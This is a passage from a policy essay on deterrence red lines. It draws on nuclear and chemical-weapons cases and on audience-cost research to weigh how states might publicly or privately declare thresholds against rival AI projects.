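### Whether the rival would understand and care

A threat also deters only if the other side knows about it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and that there is always a chance someone won't get the message. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments currently regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Both attitudes would have to change for MAIM to work.

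Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to communicate their thresholds. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have seemed absurd in 1930, and that norms follow strategic realities. If talks fail, they say, a rival would learn from the first acts of sabotage that it had crossed a line. But they also say that MAIM does not depend on the victim knowing who attacked it. These claims do not fit together well, because sabotage that passes for an ordinary fault might make a project look less worthwhile, but its managers would not learn that there was a line.

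Abecassis doubts that the threat would be severe enough to deter a rival, even one that understood it perfectly. A government that believes superintelligence would bring permanent dominance may accept a sabotage campaign that only delays its project. In the model's terms, L would be small compared with the gain. A vague threshold works worst in this case, and if L is small enough, a precise one fails too. To raise L, the deterring state would have to threaten targets beyond the AI project, which would increase the risk of war.

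Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can be useful without stopping the race. A rival that expects sabotage has to spend money on defending its data centres, which leaves less for research. If the threat applies specifically to intelligence recursion, the rival also has a reason to choose a slower and less dangerous method. To make that choice, the rival has to know which methods would provoke an attack, so a government that wants this benefit would have to be fairly precise about the threshold, even if it stayed vague about the response.

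## Red lines drawn for other states' weapons

For decades, governments have warned rivals not to build or use certain weapons, and several of those rivals went ahead anyway. These cases are the closest thing to a test of an AI threshold. Some of the warnings were against using a weapon the rival already had, but an AI development threshold is more like a warning against building one.

### Building a weapon and using one

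A chemical attack kills people at a particular place and time, and inspectors can take samples afterwards. A weapons programme goes on for years, partly in secret, with equipment that also has civilian uses. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb, and AI chips also have both civilian and military uses. The change from a civilian programme to a military one is gradual and cannot be dated to a single day.

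Unlike a state that punishes the use of gas, a state that bombs a reactor is acting on a forecast rather than answering harm already done, and other governments may regard it as the aggressor. In the United Nations debate on Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor, one delegate observed that nobody disputed the facts of the raid, only Israel's claim of self-defence.

A ban on development also requires the target to give up more than a ban on use does. A state that refrains from using its chemical weapons keeps them and can reconsider if the other side breaks its word, while a state that gives up a weapons programme has less to bargain with afterwards. Libya abandoned its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader.

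### Israel after Osirak

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, before Iraq had started it up. Two days later the Israeli government explained the strike in a statement reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Menachem Begin Administration* (1981). It said Israel would under no circumstances "allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against our people" and would defend its citizens "with all the means at our disposal". This policy became known as the Begin Doctrine, after Prime Minister Menachem Begin. It firmly commits Israel to respond but leaves the threshold vague, since "develop" could cover anything from training physicists to assembling a warhead.

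The declaration came too late to deter Iraq from building Osirak, but Iraq had received unspoken warnings. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* recounts that Israeli agents damaged the reactor's cores with explosives at a French plant in April 1979, and that they may have killed three engineers who worked for the Iraqi programme. Iraq carried on building. Without first stating a threshold, Israel moved from covert sabotage to open attack, as on the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues describe for AI.

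Experts disagreed about how dangerous the reactor was. A bomb needs at least 5 kilograms of plutonium. Iraq's scientists expected to make about 2 kilograms a year, the French estimated 4, the Israelis estimated 8, and the CIA later estimated about 1. Reiter thinks Iraq could not have diverted the material unnoticed in any case. Getting enough plutonium for one bomb would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool, with French technicians on site every day.

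What Iraq did after the strike is still disputed. By Reiter's figures, its nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Saddam Hussein brought the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar back from detention to work on it and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. On Jafar's advice, Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak had been destroyed while the real work continued elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their facilities.

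Jeremy Tamsett offers the best defence Reiter considers of the strike on Osirak. He argues that it forced Iraq to abandon plutonium for uranium enrichment, a harder route that had produced no bomb by 1991. Reiter replies that Iraq had not solved the problems of weapon design by then either, so it would have had no bomb even if Osirak had survived. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer accepts part of each case. She argues that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also pushed Iraq onto a slower technical route. Reiter, however, reports that in December 1979 Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists to build a weapon. His source is Khidhir Hamza, a defector whose reliability several former colleagues and inspectors have attacked. Braut-Hegghammer, quoted by USC Dornsife, describes the Iraqi effort before the attack as "both directionless and disorganized".

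There is only thin evidence that the declaration had an effect separate from that of the strike. Despite the doctrine, Syria later began a secret reactor with North Korean help, and Israel destroyed that too, in September 2007. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, defends both attacks in *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Institute for National Security Studies in 2018. He argues that they delayed the two programmes for far longer than the physical damage alone would have, partly because wars later consumed both countries. But he also says that Israel's enemies learned from the attacks. Iran relied on centrifuges, which it could scatter, hide and protect. Israel's policy clearly influenced how its enemies pursued nuclear technology, but it is much harder to find one that gave up because of it.

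### North Korea, 1994 to 2006

In November 1993 President Clinton said that North Korea could not be allowed to develop a nuclear bomb. American intelligence agencies already thought it more likely than not that the country had one or two, so it might already have crossed that threshold. The crisis came the next spring, when North Korea removed about 8,000 spent fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. Reprocessing them would have yielded plutonium for several more bombs, and the Pentagon drew up plans to strike the site.

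A strike risked retaliation from North Korea, whose artillery could reach Seoul. Reiter quotes General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in South Korea: "If we pull an Osirak, they will be coming south." Former President Carter flew to Pyongyang in June 1994, and that October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium programme under inspection in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

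The freeze lasted eight years. The threat of force and the fuel oil may both have contributed to it, but the record does not allow their effects to be separated. The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, by Braut-Hegghammer, cites the period as evidence that engagement restrains states like North Korea better than isolation does. North Korea also tried to get around the freeze by working secretly on uranium enrichment.

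When the United States confronted North Korea about enrichment in 2002, the agreement collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and said it had reprocessed the rods, the step that had brought the two countries close to war in 1994. This time the United States, which was invading Iraq, did little. In May 2003 President Bush said that the United States would not tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea. North Korea announced in 2005 that it had them and tested one on 9 October 2006.

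Bush's response that day included a new threshold, this time for sharing the bomb rather than having it. He warned that if North Korea transferred nuclear weapons or material to other states or terrorists, the United States would consider it a grave threat and hold North Korea fully accountable. Within a year, Israel had bombed a reactor that North Korea had helped Syria build. According to INSS, Israel's prime minister had first asked Bush to bomb it, and Bush had refused. Much of the North Korean help probably predated the October warning, so the case is not a clean test of that warning. Still, North Korea had now seen several American thresholds crossed without an American attack.

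### Netanyahu's line on enrichment

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, made the best-known attempt to set a precise threshold for weapons development on 27 September 2012, when he held up a drawing of a bomb at the UN General Assembly and drew a red line across it. He placed the line "before Iran completes the second stage of nuclear enrichment necessary to make a bomb" (IMRA, *PM Netanyahu Speech to the UN General Assembly in New York*, 2012).

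Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from its natural 0.7%. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, and weapons typically use 90%. Netanyahu's second stage was enrichment to about 20%, from which a country can reach 90% fairly quickly. He did not specify a quantity, but analysts generally took him to mean about 240 kilograms of 20% uranium in gas form, enough for one bomb after further enrichment.

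Even this line confused people. The numbers on the drawing measured progress towards a bomb. Good Morning America correctly reported that Iran was 70% of the way there, with another 20% to come from medium-enriched uranium and a final 10% after that. This put the red line at 90% of the way, but 90% is also the enrichment level of weapons-grade uranium. Israel National News' *Netanyahu draws the line* wrongly reported that Iran would face attack once it had enough uranium enriched to 90% for a bomb. An Iranian official who relied on that report would have put the threshold one stage too late.

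ACLJ's *Netanyahu Draws Red Line Iran Must Not be Allowed to Cross* quotes Netanyahu predicting that Iran would back down when faced with a clear line. The outcome looks at first like success. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear programmes, measured Iran's stock of uranium gas enriched to 20% at about 91 kilograms in August 2012, 167 in February 2013 and 196 in November 2013. The stock never reached 240 kilograms. That November, Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to stop enriching to 20% and to dilute or convert what it had. Israel did not attack, and Netanyahu condemned the agreement.

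The stock stayed down because Iran kept turning part of the gas into oxide for reactor fuel, which is harder to enrich further. But it had begun doing this before the speech, and by August 2012 it had set aside for conversion about half of the 20% gas it had produced. Sanctions were hurting its economy, and in June 2013 it elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who wanted a deal. Two weeks after the speech, Singh (2012) observed in *Defining Our Red Lines* that Iran had proceeded carefully all along. A careful government might well have stayed below Netanyahu's number on purpose, though no Iranian record is available to confirm this.

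Iran also expanded the parts of its nuclear programme that the red line didn't cover. In a speech evidently from 2013, summarised by the United Nations, Netanyahu complained that Iran had enriched three tons of uranium to 3.5% in 2012 alone and added thousands of centrifuges. He said Iran could now "race across" the red line. Larger stocks and faster centrifuges shorten the time needed to make a bomb, even if the stock of uranium enriched to 20% doesn't grow.

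### The American line on an Iranian weapon

President Obama's red line was that Iran must not obtain a nuclear weapon. Netanyahu drew his earlier, demanding that Iran not have the capability to make one. Hymans and Gratias trace the difference to a technical assumption. Under Netanyahu's position, having enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb is practically the same as having a bomb, whereas under Obama's, a good deal of work still remains.

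Obama's line gave diplomacy more time but let Iran do a lot of nuclear work without crossing it. In 2012 the Carnegie Endowment criticised his administration for singling out enrichment above 90% as the decisive sign, because Iran could infer that Washington would tolerate work on warhead design and testing. The 2015 nuclear agreement set tighter limits, capping Iran's enrichment at 3.67% under close inspection. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018.

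Iran then moved towards the threshold in steps. According to *A Redline for Iran?* (Brewer and Miller, 2021), by December 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60% and could probably have made enough weapons-grade material for a bomb within about a month. It would still have needed a year or two to build a weapon that a missile could carry, but inspectors do not track that work. President Biden had promised that Iran would never get a weapon while he was in office, and his envoy warned that the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran came "too close for comfort". Neither statement specified which step would trigger a US response.

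Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and nine days later American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Iran by then had some 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, but in March American intelligence agencies had said publicly that they did not believe it was building a weapon. By that assessment, Iran had not crossed the line that successive American presidents had declared when the United States attacked it. Trump's negotiator had drawn a different line in May, when he said that Iran could not enrich uranium at all. Iran had been enriching uranium for nearly twenty years, so this was compellence, a demand that it stop, and Iran refused.

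There is a case for acting early, because a president who waited for an assembled warhead might learn of it too late to do anything. But a rival that saw this happen could conclude that staying below a declared American threshold doesn't guarantee its safety, which would make the next assurance harder to believe.

The strikes also made Iran harder to monitor. In a commentary published during Rouhani's presidency, the Center on Global Energy Policy had argued that Washington should put access for inspectors first, because they would notice a dash for a bomb at known sites within days and a secret effort elsewhere was the likelier danger. After the bombing, Iran barred inspectors from the damaged sites, and they could no longer verify where the 60% uranium was. A second military campaign followed in 2026. In August of that year, INSS described a debate among Iran's leaders over whether to build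 a weapon after all.

This is roughly what the Belfer Center brief predicted in 2011. Braut-Hegghammer suggested that an attack may discourage a state that has barely begun a nuclear program, because starting again looks too expensive, but may speed up the decision to build a bomb in a state that has mastered the whole process. She offered this as a hypothesis, since she counted only three targeted attacks on nuclear facilities by then, and Iran's decision could still go either way.

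### Obama's line on Syrian chemical weapons

On 20 August 2012, Obama warned Syria mainly against using chemical weapons. He was answering a reporter's question at a press conference that had dealt mostly with Medicare and the presidential election. He said the red line was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", which would change his "calculus" and bring "enormous consequences" (White House, 2012).

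The public remembered a simpler rule than the one Obama had stated. ABC News' *President Obama's 'Red Line'* (2013) notes that the media shortened his words to a ban on using gas against Syrians, though he had also included moving the weapons and had left the consequences unclear. His phrase "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons meant that a small attack might not count, so his threshold was "some gas" rather than "no gas" in Schelling's terms.

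Reports of small attacks followed. In April 2013 Obama said that proof of poison gas use would be a "game changer". When a reporter asked whether that meant military action, he replied that he would have to "rethink the range of options", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Obama's 'red line' on Syria grows softer* (2013). In June his administration concluded that Syria had used sarin on a small scale, and promised the rebels more support. On 21 August the Syrian army fired rockets filled with sarin into Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The American government estimated that the attack killed more than 1,400 people.

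Obama prepared missile strikes, then decided to ask Congress to approve them first, which it looked unlikely to do. In September Russia proposed that Syria surrender its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined the treaty banning them, and by the following June it had shipped out about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but it had not declared everything. In April 2017 it used sarin again, and President Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase the attack had come from.

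In *The Thick Red Line*, Lewis and Tertrais (2017) leave open whether American policy after Ghouta was wise, but they call its execution "bungled" and say it needlessly damaged relations with France. France had been ready to strike alongside the United States when Obama turned to Congress. On this view, even a well-worded red line can fail after a rival crosses it if the states that are supposed to respond are poorly prepared.

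The red line failed to deter Syria, which used gas on a large scale a year after the warning. It partly succeeded as compellence. Syria had stayed out of the chemical weapons treaty for two decades, then joined within weeks of a specific threat of attack. No other pressure on Syria changed so sharply in those weeks, so the threat very probably mattered. The demand was also much clearer by then than the earlier phrase "a whole bunch", because the disarmament plan had lists, deadlines and inspectors.

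### Cause, sequence and the choice of cases

A rival's restraint after a warning does not by itself show that the warning worked. The evidence is stronger if the behaviour changed soon after the warning and was not already changing, if no other pressure arrived at the same time, and if the rival's leaders are on record discussing the threat.

| Threshold | Precision | What the target did next | What the declaring state did | Evidence that the line mattered |
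|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1981: no enemy may develop weapons of mass destruction | Low | Iraq expanded in secret; Syria built a reactor | Bombed Syria's reactor in 2007 | Good for concealment, weak for restraint |
| United States, 1993 to 2006: no North Korean bomb | Low | Froze plutonium work in 1994, resumed it, tested in 2006 | Negotiated, then imposed sanctions | Mixed up with aid in 1994; none later |
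| Israel, 2012: no completed stock of 20% uranium | High, though some outlets misreported it | Iran stayed below it and expanded elsewhere | Held back | Suggestive, but conversion began earlier |
| United States, from 2012: no Iranian weapon | High on the end point, low on the steps before it | Built no known weapon; reached 60% enrichment | Bombed nuclear sites in 2025; fought again in 2026 | Unclear |
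| United States, 2012: no large-scale movement or use of Syrian gas | Low | Used gas, then gave up most of its stock | Prepared strikes, then accepted disarmament | None for the warning, strong for the later threat |

Cases like these become famous when something goes wrong. If a rival's warning leads a government to privately drop the idea of a weapons programme, historians may never hear of it. Governments also tend to draw red lines for states they already suspect, which are the hardest to deter. Both biases make red lines look weaker than they are. People can also overrate red lines by crediting them with the restraint of a state that never wanted the weapon.

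In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) partly address this problem by studying both attacks on nuclear facilities since 1941 and known cases in which a state seriously considered an attack but held back. They found only two peacetime attacks, both by Israel, and concluded that a history of violent conflict is usually necessary for an attack. Because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly, they thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested. Israel and Iran exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024, and Israel's large attack followed in 2025, which fits the pattern they found. However, their data cover decisions to attack, and there is no comparable collection of warnings that rivals quietly obeyed.

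Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, questions the focus on thresholds. He thinks the early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb "focused unduly" on finding the right line and neglected Iran's goals. North Korea's case supports his argument. The country stopped its nuclear work for a time when an agreement gave it something it wanted, and later warnings that came without an offer or a credible threat of attack achieved nothing.

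### What carries over to AI

Yadlin describes a dilemma that would also apply to an AI deterrence threshold. A state can bomb a reactor safely only before it starts up, because afterwards an attack would spread fallout. Before then, few other countries accept that an attack is justified, and by the time they do, it is too late to attack safely. An AI project also becomes harder to stop as it becomes more alarming. An attack on the data centre before training ends can prevent the model from being completed, but afterwards its developers can copy the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to other sites.

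States would probably also respond to threats against AI facilities as they have to threats against nuclear ones. After the attack on Osirak, Iraq hid its nuclear programme, and Iran spread its facilities out. A government that expected attacks on its largest data centres would have reason to divide the work among smaller ones, bury them or describe them as something else. This would make the work somewhat less efficient and hide much of what a rival can now see from satellites.

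A threat by the United States or China to bomb the other's data centres would be far harder to believe than past threats against nuclear programmes, because both countries now have nuclear weapons. Israel and the United States attacked Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had them. The United States held back from attacking North Korea in 1994 for fear of a war that would endanger Seoul, and the Belfer Center brief notes that it also considered attacking China's nuclear programme during the Cold War but did not. However, Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, find that the prospect of retaliation does not reliably stop states that feel gravely threatened, though their cases end in 2000 and include no attack on an established nuclear power.

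AI also lacks an agreed measure for setting a red line. Uranium enrichment can be physically measured, and Iranian and Israeli scientists who tested the same sample would get the same number. The IAEA also publishes a standard amount, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, above which it cannot rule out a bomb. Even with these units, newspapers misread Netanyahu's drawing. Computing power can be measured too, but better algorithms can make an old limit obsolete, while the physics of uranium doesn't change. Nobody has a unit for how fully a laboratory has automated its research. Two governments might still negotiate a definition, as they have in arms control.

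AI also has no inspectorate. Netanyahu could set a limit on Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 20% because the IAEA weighed it and reported the result every three months. Iran could use the same reports to show that it was below the limit, so Israel didn't have to take its word. The outside auditors in Trump's accord with the AI companies report to company boards. If Beijing accused an American laboratory of crossing a threshold, Washington would have no report that Beijing had reason to trust.

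## Public declarations and private warnings

Netanyahu drew his red line in front of the UN General Assembly, and Obama announced his at a press conference. Either leader could have sent the same words privately through an ambassador or an intelligence chief. The rival would have learned just as much about the threshold, but voters, allies and the rival's own citizens would not have heard it. Scholars disagree about whether private threats carry less force, and about how much easier they are for a rival to comply with.

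### Why a public threat might be easier to believe

In Sagan's commitment trap, a leader carries out a threat partly because backing down would damage his reputation. Fearon (1994) argues in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* that the audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers for making an empty threat, also makes public threats easier to believe, because leaders who don't intend to act have a reason to avoid making them.

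Fearon treats a crisis as a war of attrition. At any moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate, and backing down is more damaging the longer the confrontation has gone on in public. Leaders who are bluffing tend to back down early, before the damage grows. A leader who stays in is therefore more likely to be willing to fight, and a rival who realizes this can back down before a war starts. The danger is that both leaders stay in until each would rather fight than back down.

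Suppose, using invented numbers, that a president rates fighting over an issue at −60 and giving way at −40. He would give way, and a rival who knew this could ignore him. Now suppose he makes a public threat, and abandoning it would lower his rating of giving way by 30, to −70. He would then rather fight, so the rival has to take him seriously. If he makes the threat privately, giving way stays at −40 and he would still choose it.

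Fearon concludes that the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down. Democracies should therefore be better than dictatorships at showing what they intend. He also concludes that military strength both sides can see has no direct effect on who backs down once the crisis has begun.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) calls this kind of signal "tying hands" and distinguishes it from "sinking costs", which means spending in advance, for example by mobilising troops. If the same president spends 30 on mobilisation, his payoff from fighting falls to −90 and his payoff from giving way falls to −70, so he would still rather give way. But the rival learns something, because a leader who cared little about the issue would probably not have spent the money. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater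 risk of war. Real actions often do both, since keeping an army on the border costs money and withdrawing it is embarrassing.

A private threat cannot tie a leader's hands before voters who never hear of it, but the leader can still sink costs to back it up.

### What surveys show

In the best-known test of audience costs, published in 2007, Michael Tomz asked more than 1,000 American adults to imagine that one country had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president threatened to push the invaders out and then sent no troops. The invader won in both versions. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher among people who read about the empty threat, and they attributed their disapproval to his inconsistency, lost credibility or incompetence.

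This supports the basic idea but not all of Fearon's model, in which leaders raise the cost of retreat step by step. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, a study by Robert Trager and a co-author, points out that Tomz found higher costs when a president backed down after fighting had begun, but no evidence that a display of force beforehand raised them. A president may therefore be unable to commit himself more firmly before a war starts.

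Part of the 16 points may also reflect disapproval of the threat itself. A president who threatens war and then does nothing has broken his word, but he has also made a threat that a president who stays out never made. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger separated the two effects in a 2016 experiment and found that some people do object to the threat. They concluded that earlier experiments may overstate how much the public cares about inconsistency.

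*The Generalizability of IR Experiments Beyond the United States* repeated the audience-cost experiment and three others in seven democracies and found broadly similar results to those in the United States. But all of these studies told respondents directly about the broken promise, whereas a real president can talk about something else. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that audience costs shrink sharply when the president can point to new information that made retreat sensible.

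### What historians found

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) examined crises since 1945 for evidence of audience costs and found hardly any. Leaders seldom make threats that commit them to act. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, in an earlier study of twentieth-century crises, had found no threat that created a commitment the leader did not already have. Warnings of unspecified "grave consequences" were much more common, because they left leaders free to back down.

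Voters also seem to care more about the policy than about whether the leader kept his word. When President Clinton threatened to invade Haiti in 1994, only 31% of Americans supported intervention, so he risked more by carrying out the threat than by dropping it, but Haiti's rulers still gave in. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for not carrying out a threat to use it.

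The rival also has to understand that a leader would lose something by backing down from a public declaration. During the border dispute that led to the Sino-Indian War of 1962, Mao Zedong apparently took criticism in the Indian press as a sign of what the Indian government wanted, rather than as the work of a free press that might limit Prime Minister Nehru's choices. A leader who thinks this way will not consider what a democratic opponent would lose by backing down.

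The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012. He studied about a dozen crises and found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them. According to the course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, he chose crises that involved great powers, at least one of them a democracy, and that ended without war.

Branislav Slantchev, a political scientist, replied that Trachtenberg was partly criticising a claim that is not part of the theory, which does not specify which kinds of government can generate audience costs. That is a fair description of the mathematics, which requires only that some leaders face higher costs than others, but it is less fair as a defence of Fearon, who did say that democracies should signal better.

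Defenders have a better reply, which is that audience costs could be powerful and still almost never appear in the record if leaders avoid threats they might have to abandon. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders do sometimes abandon threats, and that historians can then check what happened to those leaders. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* tries to address the problem statistically, and reports that audience costs tied leaders' hands in 78% of the pairs of states it covers and helped coerce the opponent in 75%. Those estimates depend on its statistical model, whereas historians can quote what leaders said in meetings.

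On balance, audience costs look real but small. They matter most when voters already want a hard line, which a rival could learn from an opinion poll. The evidence applies less directly to an AI threshold, because most of the research concerns threats made during a crisis, not policies announced years before one. A president could also back out of an AI threshold more easily than most, by saying that new intelligence showed people were still directing the Chinese laboratory's research.

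### Chinese audiences

A public Chinese warning could carry weight in Washington if leaders of one-party states also lose public support at home for making empty threats. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments in China about territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical crisis, and the other reminded respondents of selected recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of vague threats that came to nothing.

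Li and Chen (2018) surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults in a separate set of experiments. The government met substantial disapproval when it made empty threats or broke commitments, because respondents worried about China's international reputation.

Neither study shows that a Chinese leader would lose his job because of disapproval. Respondents may also be guarded when telling a stranger about their government. Fishing grounds and islands have an emotional history that AI research lacks, so the same people might care much less about a warning on automated laboratories.

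Protests offer another way to judge what Chinese leaders risk at home. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that the decision to allow or stifle an anti-foreign protest is informative, because protests are risky for the government and repressing them also does it harm. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* notes that Beijing often tells foreigners that popular nationalism limits its room for compromise. Beijing would have a reason to say this even if it were false.

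The finding about bluster is probably the most useful one for a foreign government. If vague threats are popular even when they lead to nothing, Washington can learn little about what China would do from a vague Chinese statement about American AI, and more from an explicit one.

### The case for a private warning

Public threats also affect the leader who receives them. Trager's *A Preference for War* gives evidence that people judge international disputes partly by fairness, so a leader can be most popular when the two sides split the disputed good equally. When a foreign leader uses aggressive language, the public sees the same compromise as imposed, and their own leader has more reason to choose war.

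Shuhei Kurizaki's 2007 model of crisis bargaining includes this problem by giving both the sender and the target of a threat a domestic audience. In the model, a private threat is less credible than a public one but easier for the target to give in to, and it can be as effective.

A less credible private threat can succeed where a more credible public one fails. In another invented example, a rival would lose 60 if the other state attacked. It thinks the chance of attack if it resists is 80% after a public threat and 50% after a private one. It would lose 20 by giving way in private, but 50 in public because of the humiliation. Resisting the public threat has an expected loss of 48, slightly less than the 50 from giving way, so the rival resists. Resisting the private threat has an expected loss of 30, more than the 20 from giving way, so it complies. If the public humiliation were milder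 and it lost only 30 by giving way, the rival would comply with the public threat too.

A rival may have reason to believe even a private threat. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* argues that threatening another state is dangerous even in private, because it changes what that state thinks of the sender. The rival might respond by arming, finding new allies or hiding its AI project. Less resolved states would often prefer to avoid this, so the threat conveys information about the sender's resolve even though it takes no money or effort to send.

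Keren Yarhi-Milo has studied how states make secret messages credible. Her *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (2013), on reassurance, argues that a leader who makes a secret promise to an enemy takes a political risk because the enemy could expose it. *Covert Communication* (2017), written with Austin Carson, extends the argument to threats, arguing that covert military action can show resolve to the governments that detect it while staying hidden from their publics.

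Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min analysed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963 to see what changed the White House's view of Soviet resolve. Soviet actions mattered most, and private statements mattered more than public ones, which were noisier. This result is almost the reverse of what Fearon's model would suggest, although it comes from one crisis and one government. But in a survey experiment that Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon ran with members of Israel's parliament, both public threats and military mobilisation made a leader look more resolved.

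### The two halves of the Cuban settlement

To settle the missile crisis, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, delivered the secret promise to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on the evening of 27 October 1962. He said the missiles would be gone in four or five months, that Moscow must not mention the arrangement, and that Washington needed an answer the next day. When the Soviets later tried to put the bargain in a letter, he handed it back. American officials kept the trade from the public for decades.

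Khrushchev had already demanded the same trade publicly. One of his assistants later recalled that no one had thought going public would make things harder for the White House. As Snyder and Borghard recount, Kennedy was willing to give up the missiles in Turkey but did not want allies to see him as an unreliable protector. Secrecy let him make a concession he could hardly have made publicly.

This differs slightly from the situation Kurizaki describes, because the state that kept its concession secret was the one making the threats. Khrushchev had to retreat publicly, and his colleagues removed him two years later, partly for his handling of Cuba. It is also hard to say how much the secret promise mattered to him. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, working from Soviet records, found that he was already moving towards withdrawal when Dobrynin's report reached Moscow.

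Audience costs do little to explain the outcome. About 70% of Americans wanted tougher measures against Cuba before the missiles became public, and Kennedy told his brother that he would have been impeached if he had done nothing. His public threats had not created that pressure. An AI settlement could follow the same pattern, with the rival complying publicly and the declaring state making concessions privately, but the rival would have to be willing to take the blame for backing down.

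### The 2022 warnings to Russia

In September 2022, as Russian forces retreated in north-eastern Ukraine, Vladimir Putin said that Russia would use every weapon available to defend its territory and that he was not bluffing. On 25 September Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said on television that nuclear use would bring "catastrophic consequences" for Russia. He added that American officials had privately explained in more detail what that meant.

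Officials used several private channels. According to Bob Woodward's *War* (2024), Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin told his Russian counterpart by telephone in October that the United States would reconsider all the limits it had placed on its role in Ukraine. In November the CIA director, William Burns, met the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service in Ankara. The White House confirmed the meeting and its subject, so the public knew about the private warning but did not know its contents.

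It is unclear how precise the warnings were. That September, The Washington Post reported that the administration had generally chosen to keep the consequences vague, which is hard to reconcile with Sullivan's account. In a 2024 newspaper interview, Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said that the Americans had threatened to destroy Russian positions in Ukraine with conventional weapons. Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, denied it. Whether or not Sikorski's description was accurate, the United States had told allies enough about the warning for one of them to describe it publicly.

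Russia did not use nuclear weapons, which is consistent with the warnings having worked. But China and India had both spoken against nuclear use, the military benefit was doubtful, and the front stabilised after Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson in November. No available Russian record shows how Putin interpreted the messages. The episode does show that a government can maintain a vague public warning alongside a more detailed private one for months.

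### Who would hear an AI threshold

The research above concerns invasions, islands and missiles. Applying it to AI is an inference, and some of the listeners are different.

A public American threshold would reach Chinese laboratories even if no official passed it on. It would also reach investors, who might charge more to finance a data centre that another state had threatened to disable. This would help the deterring state by making the project more expensive, but it could also discourage investment in data centres far below the threshold. Allies could object before they ended up supporting an attack. Chinese citizens would hear a foreign power telling their country which technology it could develop, and Trager found that this kind of language makes compromise look imposed.

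A private warning avoids most of this but can expose an intelligence source. If an American envoy told Beijing that a particular laboratory had let AI systems run experiments without human review since March, Chinese security officers would start looking for whoever told the Americans. The disclosure could also make the threat more believable, because a state that was bluffing would be less likely to give up a valuable source.

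Private messages can also become public. The recipient may publish them to make the sender look like the aggressor, or the sender may publish them itself, as Nehru did in 1959 when he released India's correspondence with China about their border. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argues that Nehru was then trapped by the nationalist anger this aroused. Snyder and Borghard reply that he had already chosen a hard line. Even if they are right, publication left him little room to change his mind.

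A message may also fail to reach anyone who can act on it. In 1950, China sent a warning over Korea through an Indian diplomat, and Washington discounted it. An AI warning from one intelligence chief to another could stay among security officials who have no authority over laboratories. The AI incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 would help only if someone receiving the warning could give orders to a laboratory.

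### One threshold, three ways of sending it

Suppose the United States has decided to act if AI systems at a Chinese laboratory design and train their successors without human direction. It could announce this threshold publicly, tell China privately, or announce part of it and share the rest privately.

| Choice | What everyone hears | What only Beijing hears |
|---|---|---|
| Public | "We will disable any Chinese project in which AI systems design and train their successors without human direction. We will not touch research that people direct." | Nothing more |
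| Private | Nothing | The same two sentences, with the evidence Washington would rely on |
| Split | "AI research beyond human direction would be a grave danger, and we would respond." | The precise two sentences and the evidence |

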